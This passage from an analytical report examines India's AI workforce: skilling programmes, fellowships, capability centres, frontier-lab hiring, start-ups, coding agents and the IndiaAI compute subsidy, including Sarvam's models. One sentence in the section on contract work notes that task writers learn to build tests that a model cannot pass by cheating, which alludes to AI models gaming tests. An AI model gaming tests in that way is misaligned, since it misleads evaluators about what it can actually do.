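Enrolment and completion figures are hard to interpret because the official categories are "enrolled/trained" and "completed/certified", so people who signed up and people who finished can appear in the same total. FutureSkills PRIME's completion rate also falls from 57% to 38% if it is calculated from the program's 3.4 million registrations.

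Other programmes lose a similar share of students. An introductory course called YUVA AI for All had about 130,000 enrolments and 80,000 completions, a completion rate of 62%, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. More than 4.1 million students have enrolled on SWAYAM, a free government platform with over 110 AI courses from leading institutes, according to the Press Information Bureau. Completions would be a much better measure than enrolments, because signing up for a free course takes only a few minutes.

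#### Finding a job

For most trainees, getting a job after earning the certificate matters most, but the totals don't measure it. Graduates who already had a job offer before taking an AI course, or who took a sales job afterwards, should not count towards the course's placement rate. The most useful comparison would be between people who got a place and similar applicants who did not.

The Prime Minister Internship Scheme, which was meant to make young Indians more employable, gives reason for caution. The government first allocated ₹10,831 crore to it for 2025–26. ThePrint, citing a parliamentary committee, reports that the government cut that sum drastically after a poor response in two pilot rounds, and that actual spending was negligible. A large budget and a shortage of jobs were not enough to move young people into companies, though the scheme covers all kinds of work, so AI trainees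 may not have the same trouble.

#### Two separate tracks

Very few lab trainees are likely to go on to research, because the labs are for people in vocational education and a level 3.5 certificate does not qualify them for a master's course. The fellowships go to students already taking engineering degrees or doctorates.

In Gujarat, 17 of the 37 planned labs are in polytechnics, whose diploma holders can enter the second year of an engineering degree. The other 20 are in industrial training institutes, which teach trades such as electrical work and machining. A talented student there would need several more years of general education before starting a degree. Scholarships for the best lab trainees to pursue engineering degrees would connect the two kinds of training, and even a hundred scholarships a year would cost little compared with the labs.

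The number of tier 2 workers that mass training will produce depends almost entirely on what share of trainees eventually become AI researchers or engineers because of the course, which nobody has measured. Andhra Pradesh would gain about 109 of these workers if one in a thousand of its certificate holders did so, or 11 if one in ten thousand did, and either number could be right. The government could narrow the range by matching certificates to payroll and university records a few years later, with the trainees' consent.

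#### Fellowships behind plan

The fellowships are a more direct route to research, but they are far behind plan. The Press Information Bureau (2025) stated in December that the government was supporting 500 PhD students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI. These were evidently targets, because seven months later the government had awarded 686 fellowships, about 5% of the 13,500 total. The ministry's 2024 answer described awarding fellowships each year to 400 undergraduates and 500 master's students, so the number awarded after more than a year was still below one year's quota.

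The number of fellows is growing quickly from a low base. An earlier count in Construction World listed 150 undergraduates, 48 postgraduates and only 3 PhD students. IMPRI's *IndiaAI Data Labs Network* put the total at a little over 200 in July 2025, and it had more than tripled a year later. Tamil Nadu and Gujarat alone now have 39 PhD fellows.

Most undergraduate awards support a first project rather than a research career. Seven students at Chandigarh University received ₹100,000 (about $1,200) each, according to a university press release in New York Statesman, *7 Chandigarh University Students Win Prestigious IndiaAI Fellowship*. The newspaper Madhyamam reported in October 2026 that fellowships are worth up to ₹200,000. The Chandigarh students' projects include software that spots traffic violations on camera and software that corrects yoga poses. These are good exercises for students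 because they involve collecting data, training a model and finding out why it fails.

### Mass training and the shortage of researchers

Training large numbers of people at a basic level is worthwhile because hospitals, farms and local governments need staff who can choose an AI tool, check its output and prepare their own data. The dairy cooperative Amul in Gujarat, for instance, has been allocated some of the mission's subsidised computing and will need people who understand both milk collection and data. Trained annotators could also help Indian developers, who have few well-labelled datasets in Indian languages. Broad access to training also lets talented students discover an interest in AI that they would not have found at school.

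The main objection to this training is that India has a greater need for advanced researchers. Suri (2025), in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for Carnegie India, argues that the country's AI workforce is already concentrated at the lower levels and is weakest in advanced research. He notes that government strategies recommend more AI courses but do not address why the best researchers leave. He proposes that 25 to 30 universities train the next generation of researchers, and that governments and companies invest heavily in four to six research centres with internationally competitive salaries.

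Suri supports mass training and wants at least 25 technology companies to make commitments like Microsoft's promise to give 10 million people basic AI skills over five years. Companies will probably pay for much of this training themselves, but they have less reason to fund a doctorate because the graduate may take the results to a competitor.

This argument is strong for courses for working professionals in Bengaluru, some of whom will be eligible for Karnataka's 63,200 places, because many of their employers would have trained them anyway. It is much weaker for the labs in Kohima or Muzaffarpur, where few technology companies recruit, so public money pays for training that would probably not happen otherwise.

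Basic skills may also lose their value. Suri warned in February 2025 that many engineering graduates might be unable to compete with AI for simple coding tasks, and coding models have improved greatly since then. Routine annotation is also at risk, because models can now label much of the easy data, leaving only the difficult cases for people. The labs would serve students better by spending more time on checking a model's mistakes, which requires judgement and some knowledge of the subject.

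#### What holds research back

The government has also funded research, but the amounts are small for the purpose. It allocated ₹990 crore over five years to three earlier AI centres of excellence, which Suri estimates at roughly $7 million a year for each centre. That would pay 35 researchers $200,000 each, with nothing left for computing. He also notes that India spends about 0.6% of its national output on all research and development, compared with 3% to 4% in countries known for innovation.

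Moving money from the labs to doctorates would not solve this, because a lack of supervisors and working institutions is, for now, at least as much of an obstacle as a lack of funds. The planned cost of the 27 NIELIT labs is tiny compared with the mission's unspent funds, and the government has not filled the fellowships it already offers. The Anusandhan National Research Foundation, set up to finance research across the sciences, has also had trouble using its money. It used none of its ₹2,000 crore budget in its first two years and had spent 61% of its 2025–26 budget by March 2026 (Sachdeva, 2026, *ANRF spent just 61% of its budget for 2025-2026*).

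Training new supervisors takes a long time. If all 500 planned PhD fellows finished and stayed, they would add about 5% to the roughly 9,300 AI authors and inventors with doctorates in India. Dividing the fellows among 50 institutes would give each institute ten, probably too few to create many strong research groups. Suri's shorter list of universities would give each university 17 to 20. The fellows would learn more from one another, but fewer regions would have a research group.

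Support for young lecturers may be the most useful compromise. The ministry's 2014 Visvesvaraya scheme already funds PhD students and young faculty in electronics and IT, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser's *Government of India Expands AI Driven Skilling*. Doctoral students could train at a strong institute and then receive a research grant if they took a post at a state university. Parliament's science committee has recommended extending the national foundation's work in a similar way, with leading institutes partnering with more state institutions. Even three active AI researchers at a university in Patna could supervise master's projects and teach the engineering students whom the nearby labs do not serve.

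## The jobs in which engineers learn frontier work

People learn to train large models mainly at work, from colleagues who have done it before and with computing that few universities can afford. India has many AI jobs but few that involve training large models. Google DeepMind advertises for researchers there, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not. They mainly hire Indian staff to sell their models and help customers use them. Most multinationals in India build on other companies' models.

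A job teaches frontier skills if it lets an engineer change the training of a large model and then see the effect. An engineer who connects a finished model to a bank's customer records learns a lot about software and the model's mistakes, but can't change the training that caused those mistakes.

### Global capability centres

The *Nasscom-Zinnov GCC Landscape Report 2026* counts 2,117 global capability centres in India in the financial year to March 2026, with 2.36 million staff and $98.4 billion in revenue. Deccan Herald (2026) reports that about 250,000 of the staff are AI professionals and that more than 1,200 centres use AI or machine learning.

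The figure of 250,000 must rest on a broad definition, because Interface's data imply about the same number of AI workers, across all three tiers, in all of India. If both figures were right, IT services companies, start-ups and universities would have almost none. Zeki counts only a fifth as many AI authors and inventors in the country.

A typical AI team at one of these centres takes a model from an outside supplier, connects it to the company's data and tests whether it is reliable enough to use. Some teams also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples from the business. Nearly nine in ten large centres now run products or global projects instead of routine support, according to the trade publication AI Spectrum India. Running a product is better experience than routine support, because a team that looks after one for years learns how it fails. But a retailer or an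 insurer has no reason to train a large model that it can rent. The main exceptions are the Indian offices of companies that build their own models, which are a small part of the total.

Pay varies widely between employers:

| Group | Annual pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Software professionals in Karnataka, median | $12,000 | Government of Karnataka |
| All staff at capability centres, average | at most about $41,700 | Calculated from Nasscom and Zinnov |
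| Senior AI engineers at Google, Meta or Microsoft in India | over $118,000, including stock and bonuses | AI Spectrum India |
| Machine learning engineers in the United States, average | about $200,000 | AI Spectrum India |

The second row is revenue divided by staff. Average pay must be lower than this figure, because a centre's revenue, which is mostly what its parent company pays for its work, also has to cover offices and equipment.

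According to AI Spectrum India, even well-paid Indian specialists earn a tenth of what they could in California. But its own figures suggest that the gap is less than twofold for senior engineers at the largest technology companies, although they understate the gap by comparing senior Indians with average Americans. These companies can therefore keep some very good people in India if the work is interesting enough.

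The parent companies own the centres' products, but the engineers take what they have learned to their next employer. India therefore gains people who can run large software systems and manage international teams, but very few who have trained a large model.

### Research posts in Bengaluru

Google DeepMind offers frontier work in India. Its June 2026 vacancy, *Research Scientist, AQUA, DeepMind* (2026), is for a researcher in Bengaluru who would develop new reinforcement learning methods for AI agents. The team tests its methods at scale and applies the results to Gemini, Google's main family of models. Its members design, train and evaluate models, and can see whether their ideas work.

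Google DeepMind's *Post-Doctoral Researcher, PhD, 2026 Start, DeepMind (Fixed-Term Contract)* (2026) also advertises fixed-term research posts in the city. A third vacancy, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, AnthroKrishi*, is with a team that models the world's farmland from satellite data. The work is research, but it teaches less about training large language models.

These vacancies don't show how many researchers Google DeepMind employs in Bengaluru. Few Indian engineers would qualify for them. The reinforcement learning post requires a doctorate or equivalent experience, two years' work with machine learning software, and publications at conferences such as NeurIPS. Few lead authors of NeurIPS papers work in India. The job would suit someone returning from an American laboratory or finishing a doctorate at a leading Indian institute. New PhDs could probably join most easily through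 the fixed-term posts.

Microsoft Research, which has had a laboratory in Bengaluru since 2005, takes people earlier in their careers, through fellowships that give recent graduates a year or two of supervised research. Many fellows then leave for doctorates abroad, so a good laboratory can train people who might otherwise never have tried research and also increase emigration.

Google and Microsoft own the models and code that their Indian researchers produce, but Indian institutions benefit when these researchers publish, supervise interns, teach or leave to start a company.

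### What OpenAI and Anthropic hire for

OpenAI has offices in Mumbai, Bengaluru and Delhi, with teams that help businesses integrate its technology, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Raji, who heads technology for the company's applications, did not say how many people work on those teams.

OpenAI listed 805 vacancies on an undated version of its careers page, probably from late 2026. Only two named an Indian city as the sole location. One was for a marketing lead in Mumbai. The other was for a manager in Bengaluru who would recruit and coach staff to help large customers put AI to use, according to Makhana Mornings' *What global AI companies are hiring for in India* (2026). OpenAI separately advertised for an engineer in Delhi, Mumbai or Bengaluru to help customers turn prototypes into working systems.

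Two vacancies would be too few to show that OpenAI avoids hiring researchers in India. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) reports that research made up only 7% of OpenAI's open roles in March and 12% of Anthropic's. Even if research made up the same share of OpenAI's vacancies in every country, two vacancies in India would probably not include a research job.

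The locations of its research vacancies are better evidence. The careers page lists 35 openings for researchers, research engineers and research scientists, not counting one in human resources. Of these, 29 are in San Francisco, one is in London and one is in Zurich. The other four cover several locations that the list does not name, which could include an Indian city, though this is unlikely.

Brazil has a similar mix of jobs. All six vacancies in São Paulo involve customers, partnerships or marketing. OpenAI seems to treat both countries mainly as markets, so the lack of research jobs in Bengaluru is probably weak evidence about the quality of Indian engineers. A company with most of its researchers in one city has good reasons to put new researchers there too, since they share computing, supervise each other's experiments and need tight security around unreleased models.

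Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office in February 2026. It announced that its Indian team would help customers design and build products with Claude, its AI model. Its vacancies fit that description. *Solutions Architect, Applied AI* (2026) is for a technical adviser who works with large companies before they buy, and *Applied AI Engineer, Beneficial Deployments* is for an engineer who helps non-profits use Claude.

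On 3 December Anthropic said it would open an "applied frontier AI lab" in India in early 2027. A small team of local engineers will work with government agencies, research institutions and non-profits, according to IANS's *Anthropic to open applied frontier AI lab in India in early 2027* (2026). The lab will use existing Claude models and will not develop new base models, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic计划在印度设立应用前沿AI实验室，预计2027年初运营* (2026). Its engineers could still become very good at testing advanced models on difficult tasks, such as giving medical or farming advice in local languages. Public institutions that work with them may learn how to judge an AI supplier's promises.

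India can also influence models without hosting the researchers. Raji told Business Standard that OpenAI studies how Indians switch between Hindi and English in one conversation, and that it licenses data from Indian companies. But the people who use this material to improve models, and learn how to do so through that work, are probably mostly in San Francisco.

### Contract work for the laboratories

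Laboratories also buy work from people who never join their staff. A doctor might write a hard medical question with an ideal answer and a marking guide. A programmer might turn a real software bug into a task, with automatic tests that check whether an AI model has fixed it. Laboratories can use these tasks to evaluate a model or to train it with reinforcement learning.

The laboratories advertise few of these jobs themselves. When Denain and Hutcheson looked in March, only xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was openly recruiting people to label data, with 27 openings. They concluded that the other laboratories outsource this work or recruit for it less visibly. Anthropic had a team that built training environments and managed outside suppliers of them. OpenAI's later list has six vacancies, all in San Francisco, for people who plan, buy or build software for human data.

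This division of labour limits what contractors can learn. A programmer in Pune or Nairobi who writes coding tasks learns what current models get wrong and how to write a test that a model can't pass by cheating. This knowledge is valuable, especially for evaluating models. But contractors rarely find out whether the laboratory used their tasks in training or whether the tasks made the model better.

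The best-known pay figures are old and concern simpler work. In 2023, TIME reported that Kenyans labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through the outsourcing company Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The Washington Post reported the same year that many Filipinos working through a platform owned by Scale AI, an American data company, earned less than the local minimum wage and had trouble getting paid. An experienced programmer can charge far more for a difficult coding task. However, suppliers seldom publish their rates by country, so it is hard to tell how much of a laboratory's payment reaches the worker.

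Some contracts bring more lasting benefits to the country where the work is done. Anthropic is working with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of how well models handle Indian tasks in fields such as agriculture and law. Specialists from two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, are helping to decide what counts as a good answer. Anthropic intends to publish the tests, which would let Indian researchers use them on any model.

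### Start-ups with little money and few PhDs

A start-up that trains its own models could give engineers the practice that larger employers in India do not. Outlook Business compares the 20 most-funded AI start-ups in India with the top 20 in the United States, using figures from the data company Tracxn.

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 35 | 47 |
| Founders with a PhD | 3 | 25 |
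| Average funding raised | $13 million | $2.8 billion |
| Start-ups at Series B or later | none | more than half |

In a Series B round, investors usually fund the expansion of a company that has shown some success. Fourteen of the 20 Indian companies were still at the seed stage, the earliest stage of funding. Two of the three founders with PhDs are at Sarvam AI, which trains models for Indian languages.

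The figures are undated, and one large investment could change them noticeably. An extra $100 million for any one of the 20 Indian companies would raise their average from $13 million to $18 million. A few very large companies probably also inflate the American average, so the gap between typical companies is smaller than 215-fold, though still very large. Anthropic spent about as much as the Indian average of $13 million on computing and infrastructure every three hours in the third quarter of 2026.

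The Series B count also excludes companies with Indian founders and an American headquarters. Outlook Business treats Emergent, which makes software for building apps, as an American company with an Indian-born founder, while Anthropic includes it among India's start-ups. A company like this can employ engineers in India even though its funding counts towards the American total.

Money seems a more immediate problem for Indian AI founders than a lack of research degrees. Kailash Nadh, the chief technology officer of the brokerage Zerodha, told Outlook Business that AI is very different from the internet boom, which was mostly about delivering goods and handling transactions, and many in the industry conclude that founders now need research training. But only three of the 20 Indian companies were working on foundation models, and at least one of those three has no founder with a PhD. Even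 a founder with a doctorate can't train a frontier model on $13 million, but an investor willing to spend $500 million on a laboratory could recruit researchers.

The two shortages reinforce each other. Indian universities assess professors on administrative work and the number of papers they publish, and research grants are limited. As a result, few doctoral projects become companies, which leaves investors with few successful examples to encourage them. Siddharth Panwar, who took a PhD in India after studying at Arizona and Stanford, got little institutional backing when he founded NeuroDx in 2022 to detect epilepsy from brain signals.

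People returning from the leading laboratories could help with both. Shyamal Anadkat, who spent nearly four years at OpenAI, has returned to India to start a company and is hiring, according to Business Today's *Former OpenAI executive returns to India* (2026). As of June, he had not said what the company would do. If it trains models, a few young engineers will learn from someone with frontier experience without leaving India.

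### AI coding agents and the first job

AI coding agents now write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Raji told Business Standard that nearly all OpenAI staff, including finance and legal teams, use the company's agent, Codex, and that the amount of text it processes for them has risen 17-fold in a year. He said AI lets smaller teams build products with fewer resources, but that OpenAI had not studied how this affects India's IT services industry.

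Many Indian engineers start in that industry. A graduate joins a large services company and fixes faults, writes tests and makes small changes to other people's software. After three or four years, the engineer moves to a capability centre or a product company, often for 60% to 100% more pay, according to AI Spectrum India. Coding agents do the early tasks well. A services company that gives them to an agent saves money, but it also trains fewer people for other employers to hire later. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because the harm is spread across the whole industry.

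This year's fall in IT services vacancies is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it, because demand from capability centres rose by the same percentage. If coding agents were replacing engineers everywhere, the centres should have cut back too. Multinationals may instead be moving work from outside suppliers to their own offices, and weak demand from foreign customers could also explain much of the fall. The vacancy figures don't separate graduates from experienced staff, so they cannot show whether companies are cutting entry-level jobs.

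Employers seem to want experience that beginners lack. AI Spectrum India cites a TeamLease Digital estimate that India has one qualified engineer for every ten generative AI vacancies, and a ManpowerGroup survey in which 82% of Indian employers had trouble filling jobs. Both companies make money from recruitment, so they benefit from talk of a shortage. But a shortage of experienced engineers can easily coexist with a surplus of graduates, and the surplus makes the shortage worse within a few years because graduates who can't find jobs don't gain experience.

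The services companies are also training their existing staff. Tata Consultancy Services trained about 350,000 employees in AI and related skills in a single year, and Wipro trained about 220,000. This protects current employees but doesn't help graduates who can't find a job.

OpenAI's vacancies suggest that coding agents have not ended demand for software engineers. The company lists more than 100 openings with that title, although nearly everyone there uses Codex. Only one of them, in San Francisco, is with the "emerging talent" team, and it appears to be for newcomers starting in 2027. One advertisement can lead to many hires, and some of the other jobs may accept beginners. Still, a young engineer in India is unlikely to find a first job at OpenAI.

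#### More work for small teams

Coding agents could also help engineers who live far from the established hubs. A team of five in a small city can now build software that once needed a much larger staff, and sell it anywhere. Emergent had two million users and annual recurring revenue of $25 million within five months, and Anthropic says the company built its product entirely with Claude. At CRED, an Indian financial technology company, teams delivered new features twice as fast with Anthropic's coding tool. Both examples come from Anthropic, which sells the tools and naturally chose successful customers.

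In August, GWC Data.AI, a services company and Anthropic partner, agreed with the Tamil Nadu government to hire more than 1,000 AI and data professionals within a year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GWC Data.AI To Create 1,000 AI Jobs In Tamil Nadu* (2026). The jobs would be in Hosur, Dharmapuri, Salem and Tirupattur, which engineers usually have to leave to find this kind of work. If the company follows through, the four towns will gain an average of more than 250 jobs each, which would make it worthwhile for local colleges to teach these skills well.

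Most of the work at GWC Data.AI will be applying and connecting AI systems, so it won't produce frontier researchers directly. It could still replace some of the entry-level jobs that the large services companies no longer offer. How much beginners learn will depend largely on whether they have to understand and correct what an agent writes or only pass it on to the customer. An engineer who spends two years reviewing an agent's mistakes with a good supervisor may learn faster than one who spends them writing routine tests by hand.

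AI agents can write the software for a training run, monitor its progress and suggest the next experiment, which used to require a team of specialists. But engineers who want to train models still face a larger obstacle, which is getting access to chips. A small group in Salem with a good idea would still need someone to pay for thousands of hours of computing to find out whether it works.

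## India's shared computing programme and what it can train

A small group in Salem that needs chips can apply to the IndiaAI Mission, which pays part of the cost of renting GPUs in private data centres. The Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, costs about ₹92 ($1.08) an hour after the subsidy, a little over half the market price. Indian teams have trained large models from scratch this way, but the programme has too few chips, split among too many companies, to train a frontier model. Researchers and students receive less than 1% of the subsidy.

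### From bid to booking

When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set a target of 10,000 or more GPUs, according to narendramodi.in's *Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*. The electronics and IT ministry asks data-centre companies to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, so the government does not buy most of the chips itself. The successful bidders, which include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta, become providers. Officials call a GPU "onboarded" once a provider has agreed to offer it.

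Start-ups, academics, students and government bodies then apply through an online portal, and a committee decides who gets support. Approved users book time and pay part of the price. The government pays the provider the rest, usually up to 40%.

By March 2026 the mission had added 38,231 GPUs and approved 190 projects, and users paid an average of about ₹65 an hour, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the average winning bid after three rounds was about ₹115, and the bid for an H100 about ₹140. These prices imply a subsidy of 43% on the average GPU and 34% on an H100.

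*Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes India's average of ₹65 as nearly a third of the global average cost. The comparison is flattering because the Indian average includes cheaper chips such as Intel's Gaudi 2, for which the lowest bid was ₹57 before any subsidy. Training a large language model usually requires an H100 or better.

### How many of the chips are in use

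Onboarded GPUs may not be running yet. By June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the roughly 34,000 GPUs the government had approved.

| Stage | What it means | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarded | A provider has agreed to offer the GPU | 38,231 in March 2026 |
| Installed | The GPU is running in a data centre | About 17,300 in June 2025 |
| Allocated | An approved project may use the time | 9.3 million GPU-hours by July 2026 |
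| Used | The project has run its work | Not in the official totals |

The allocation figure comes from ministers' replies to parliament, which also gave higher counts of 237 projects and 15 providers, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The allocation is surprisingly small, because all 38,231 GPUs running continuously could supply 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days.

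It also conflicts with the amount of money committed. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan's *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* cites ThePrint's count of 304 approvals up to 8 October, worth ₹1,275 crore (about $150 million) in subsidy. Dividing that sum by the official hours gives ₹1,368 of subsidy per GPU-hour, almost ten times the full hourly bid price of an H100. The approvals made between July and October can hardly explain the gap. Officials may have counted hours per eight-GPU server instead of per GPU, which would bring the subsidy down to a more plausible ₹171 per GPU-hour.

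The subsidy is probably the better guide to how much computing the government has promised. If the government pays the whole average bid price, ₹1,275 crore buys about 111 million GPU-hours, a third of what the onboarded chips could supply in a year. If it pays only the ₹50 difference between the bid and the user's price, the subsidy covers about 255 million GPU-hours, or three-quarters of a year's supply.

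Demand has been weaker than the government expected. A senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to encourage providers to sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial prices, until Indian demand grows. This would keep the data centres in business, but when foreign companies rent the GPUs, the only people in India who gain skills are the technicians who maintain the hardware.

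### More chips and a second phase

In February 2026 the electronics and IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised 20,000 more GPUs "in the coming weeks", according to NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000*. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, a ministry web page last updated that November, still gives the official total as more than 38,000. The latest bidding round, under way in October, is for 10,000 GPUs.

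In that round, the government will buy five years of GPU time from the successful bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. Until now, providers have earned money only when someone used their chips. Ten thousand GPUs running day and night for five years would supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the average bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour, that would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the mission's entire computing budget of roughly ₹4,560 crore. The ministry will need a larger budget unless it gets lower prices or buys only part of each chip's time.

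In January Vaishnaw announced a second phase of the India AI Mission with more money, and he expected the first to end in five or six months, as Athrady reports in *Centre to roll out India AI Mission 2.0 with bigger funding*. The second phase would concentrate on research and innovation, according to Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026). But in October the ministry was still buying chips under the original mission.

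*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reports that companies asked the government in September 2025 to double the mission's budget, and that an official said the government was not considering this. A year later, Jagran reported a call for Punjab to receive a fair share of a proposed National Frontier AI and Compute Fund of ₹20,000 crore (about $2.4 billion), nearly twice the current mission's budget.

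A larger budget would help only if the ministry could spend it, and the existing mission has struggled to spend the money it has. The government's new fund for research and development in industry has also been slow to spend. Its allocation for 2025–26 was revised from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026).

### What 4,000 GPUs can train in 90 days

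Suppose one team gets 4,000 H100s for 90 days, close to the 4,096 that the mission allotted to the start-up Sarvam AI in 2025. The cost and the amount of computing follow from a few multiplications:

- 4,000 GPUs × 24 hours × 90 days = 8.64 million GPU-hours.
- 8.64 million GPU-hours × ₹92 = about ₹79.5 crore, or $9.4 million.
- An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, so a well-run job gets about 40% of that peak.
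- 8.64 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is a lot of computing for less than $10 million.

| Training run | Operations | Compared with the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B, pre-training | about 7.4 × 10²³ | one-seventeenth |
| Largest K2-Horizon model, first two stages | about 2.4 × 10²⁴ | one-fifth |
| 4,000 H100s for 90 days | about 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
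| Level that Epoch AI expected about ten models to pass by 2026 | 10²⁶ | 8 times |
| Grok 4 (2025), as estimated by Epoch AI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 times |

The team could train a model well beyond anything India has yet produced, but it would fall far short of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Today's leading models have probably used more computing power than Grok 4 did.

Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s. At ₹92 an hour each, they would cost about ₹640 crore ($75 million), roughly a seventh of the mission's computing budget. Even at the unsubsidised bid price, they would cost under a quarter of that budget, so India could pay for one run of this size. Finding enough chips in one place would be harder. They need to be together because GPUs in a large training run constantly exchange results and need very fast connections. The first bidding round brought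 in 12,896 H100s, and ten companies shared that round's contracts.

A team with only enough computing time for one training run would have none left for experiments, so it would have to copy a published recipe closely.

The largest data centres have far more computing power than India's programme. Elon Musk planned to install about 550,000 Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the first phase of Colossus 2, in Tennessee, each roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100. Even if every GPU in India's programme were an H100, that first phase would have about 36 times as much computing power.

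India's private sector may soon have far more computing power than the public programme. Yotta said in August that it would order 50,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 45,000 GB300s, according to Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026). If Yotta connected all the GB300s, a customer who rented them for 90 days could carry out about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. But an Indian start-up would have to outbid foreign companies to rent them.

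### What the funded teams have built

The government received more than 500 proposals to build foundation models and first chose 12 teams, including Soket AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra's research arm. It now supports 20 proposals, eight of them for small language models. Applicants keep the intellectual property.

#### Sarvam AI

Sarvam has published the most about its work. Its first large effort, Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, was a fine-tuned version of a model from the French company Mistral, according to Build Fast with AI. Less than a year later, it had trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* says that the company did all the training, including pre-training and reinforcement learning, in India on the mission's chips.

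This is the programme's most important result so far for frontier talent, because engineers learn far more of the craft from pre-training than from fine-tuning. Sarvam's engineers also wrote their own reinforcement learning system and designed their own tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. Tokenisers designed mainly for English often break words in Indian languages into many pieces, which makes models slower and more expensive to use in those languages.

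Sarvam 105B was trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*, and Sarvam 30B on 16 trillion, according to daily.dev's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Sarvam 105B uses about 10.3 billion. Its pre-training took about 7.4 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

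At 40% efficiency, that is about 515,000 GPU-hours, or just over five days on 4,096 H100s. At ₹92 an hour, the final pre-training run would then have cost about ₹4.7 crore ($560,000). Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently, so the real run may have taken two or three times as long. Sarvam would still have had most of its allotted time left for the smaller model, reinforcement learning and experiments.

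Sarvam AI reports that its model scores 88.3 on AIME 25, a set of problems from an American school mathematics competition, and 49.5 on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. It also reports that the model wins 90% of comparisons in Indian languages. The English-language results are roughly level with those of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, both from the first four months of 2025, so Sarvam was about a year behind the leaders when it released the model. That is a good result for a new team with a few thousand chips. The Indian-language result matters more to Sarvam's customers, though the company chose the tests itself.

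Sarvam still depends heavily on American technology. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* describes how Sarvam used Nvidia chips, networking equipment, training software and Nemotron datasets. Nvidia says engineers from the two companies also worked together to make the 30-billion-parameter model run faster. They modelled typical customer traffic, with long questions and short answers, and adjusted how the model stored and reused text it had already processed. Sarvam's engineers therefore had expert help with a skill scarce in India, from a supplier with an obvious interest in selling more chips.

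#### Investors and Chinese models

Sarvam is now well funded by Indian standards. In June it raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, including $150 million from the IT services company HCLTech, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). The amount raised is 18 times the average total funding of India's leading AI start-ups in Tracxn's undated figures. At $2 a GPU-hour, the money could pay for one training run of more than 10²⁶ operations if Sarvam spent it on nothing else.

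The government may benefit too. It planned to take 1% to 2% of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. That stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the June valuation.

In November Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets customers use several AI models hosted in India. Besides Sarvam's own model, it offers open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI, which caused an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). That same week, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan had warned that reliance on foreign models could make India a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

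According to a November 2026 article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, the government denied that Sarvam had misused public support, and Sarvam said its commercial service runs on GPUs bought with private money. If that is true, the complaint about subsidies is weak. Hosting the models in India also keeps customers' data in the country, regardless of who trained the models. The stronger concern is that Sarvam may find it more profitable to host other companies' models than to train its own. Its engineers would then become very good at running models cheaply but gradually lose the more expensive skill of pre-training.

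Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, describes Sarvam's strategy of including local languages and deployment help in its product. Chinese developers have little incentive to perfect their models in Odia or Kannada, which gives Sarvam a commercial reason to keep training its own.

#### BharatGen and the others

BharatGen is a group of public institutions led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Its Param2 model, released in February 2026, has 17 billion parameters and was also trained from scratch. Param2 is much smaller than Sarvam's larger model, but BharatGen may do more than Sarvam to train researchers. A university can put doctoral students on the project and publish what went wrong, whereas a company hires engineers who can already do most of the job.

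Two other funded companies have released more specialised models. Gnani AI's takes in speech and replies in speech, and Avataar AI's generates video. Speech suits a country where many people would rather talk to a computer than type. A speech team also learns to handle large datasets and run experiments, though usually with far fewer chips than a language model needs.

### Whether access to chips keeps researchers in India

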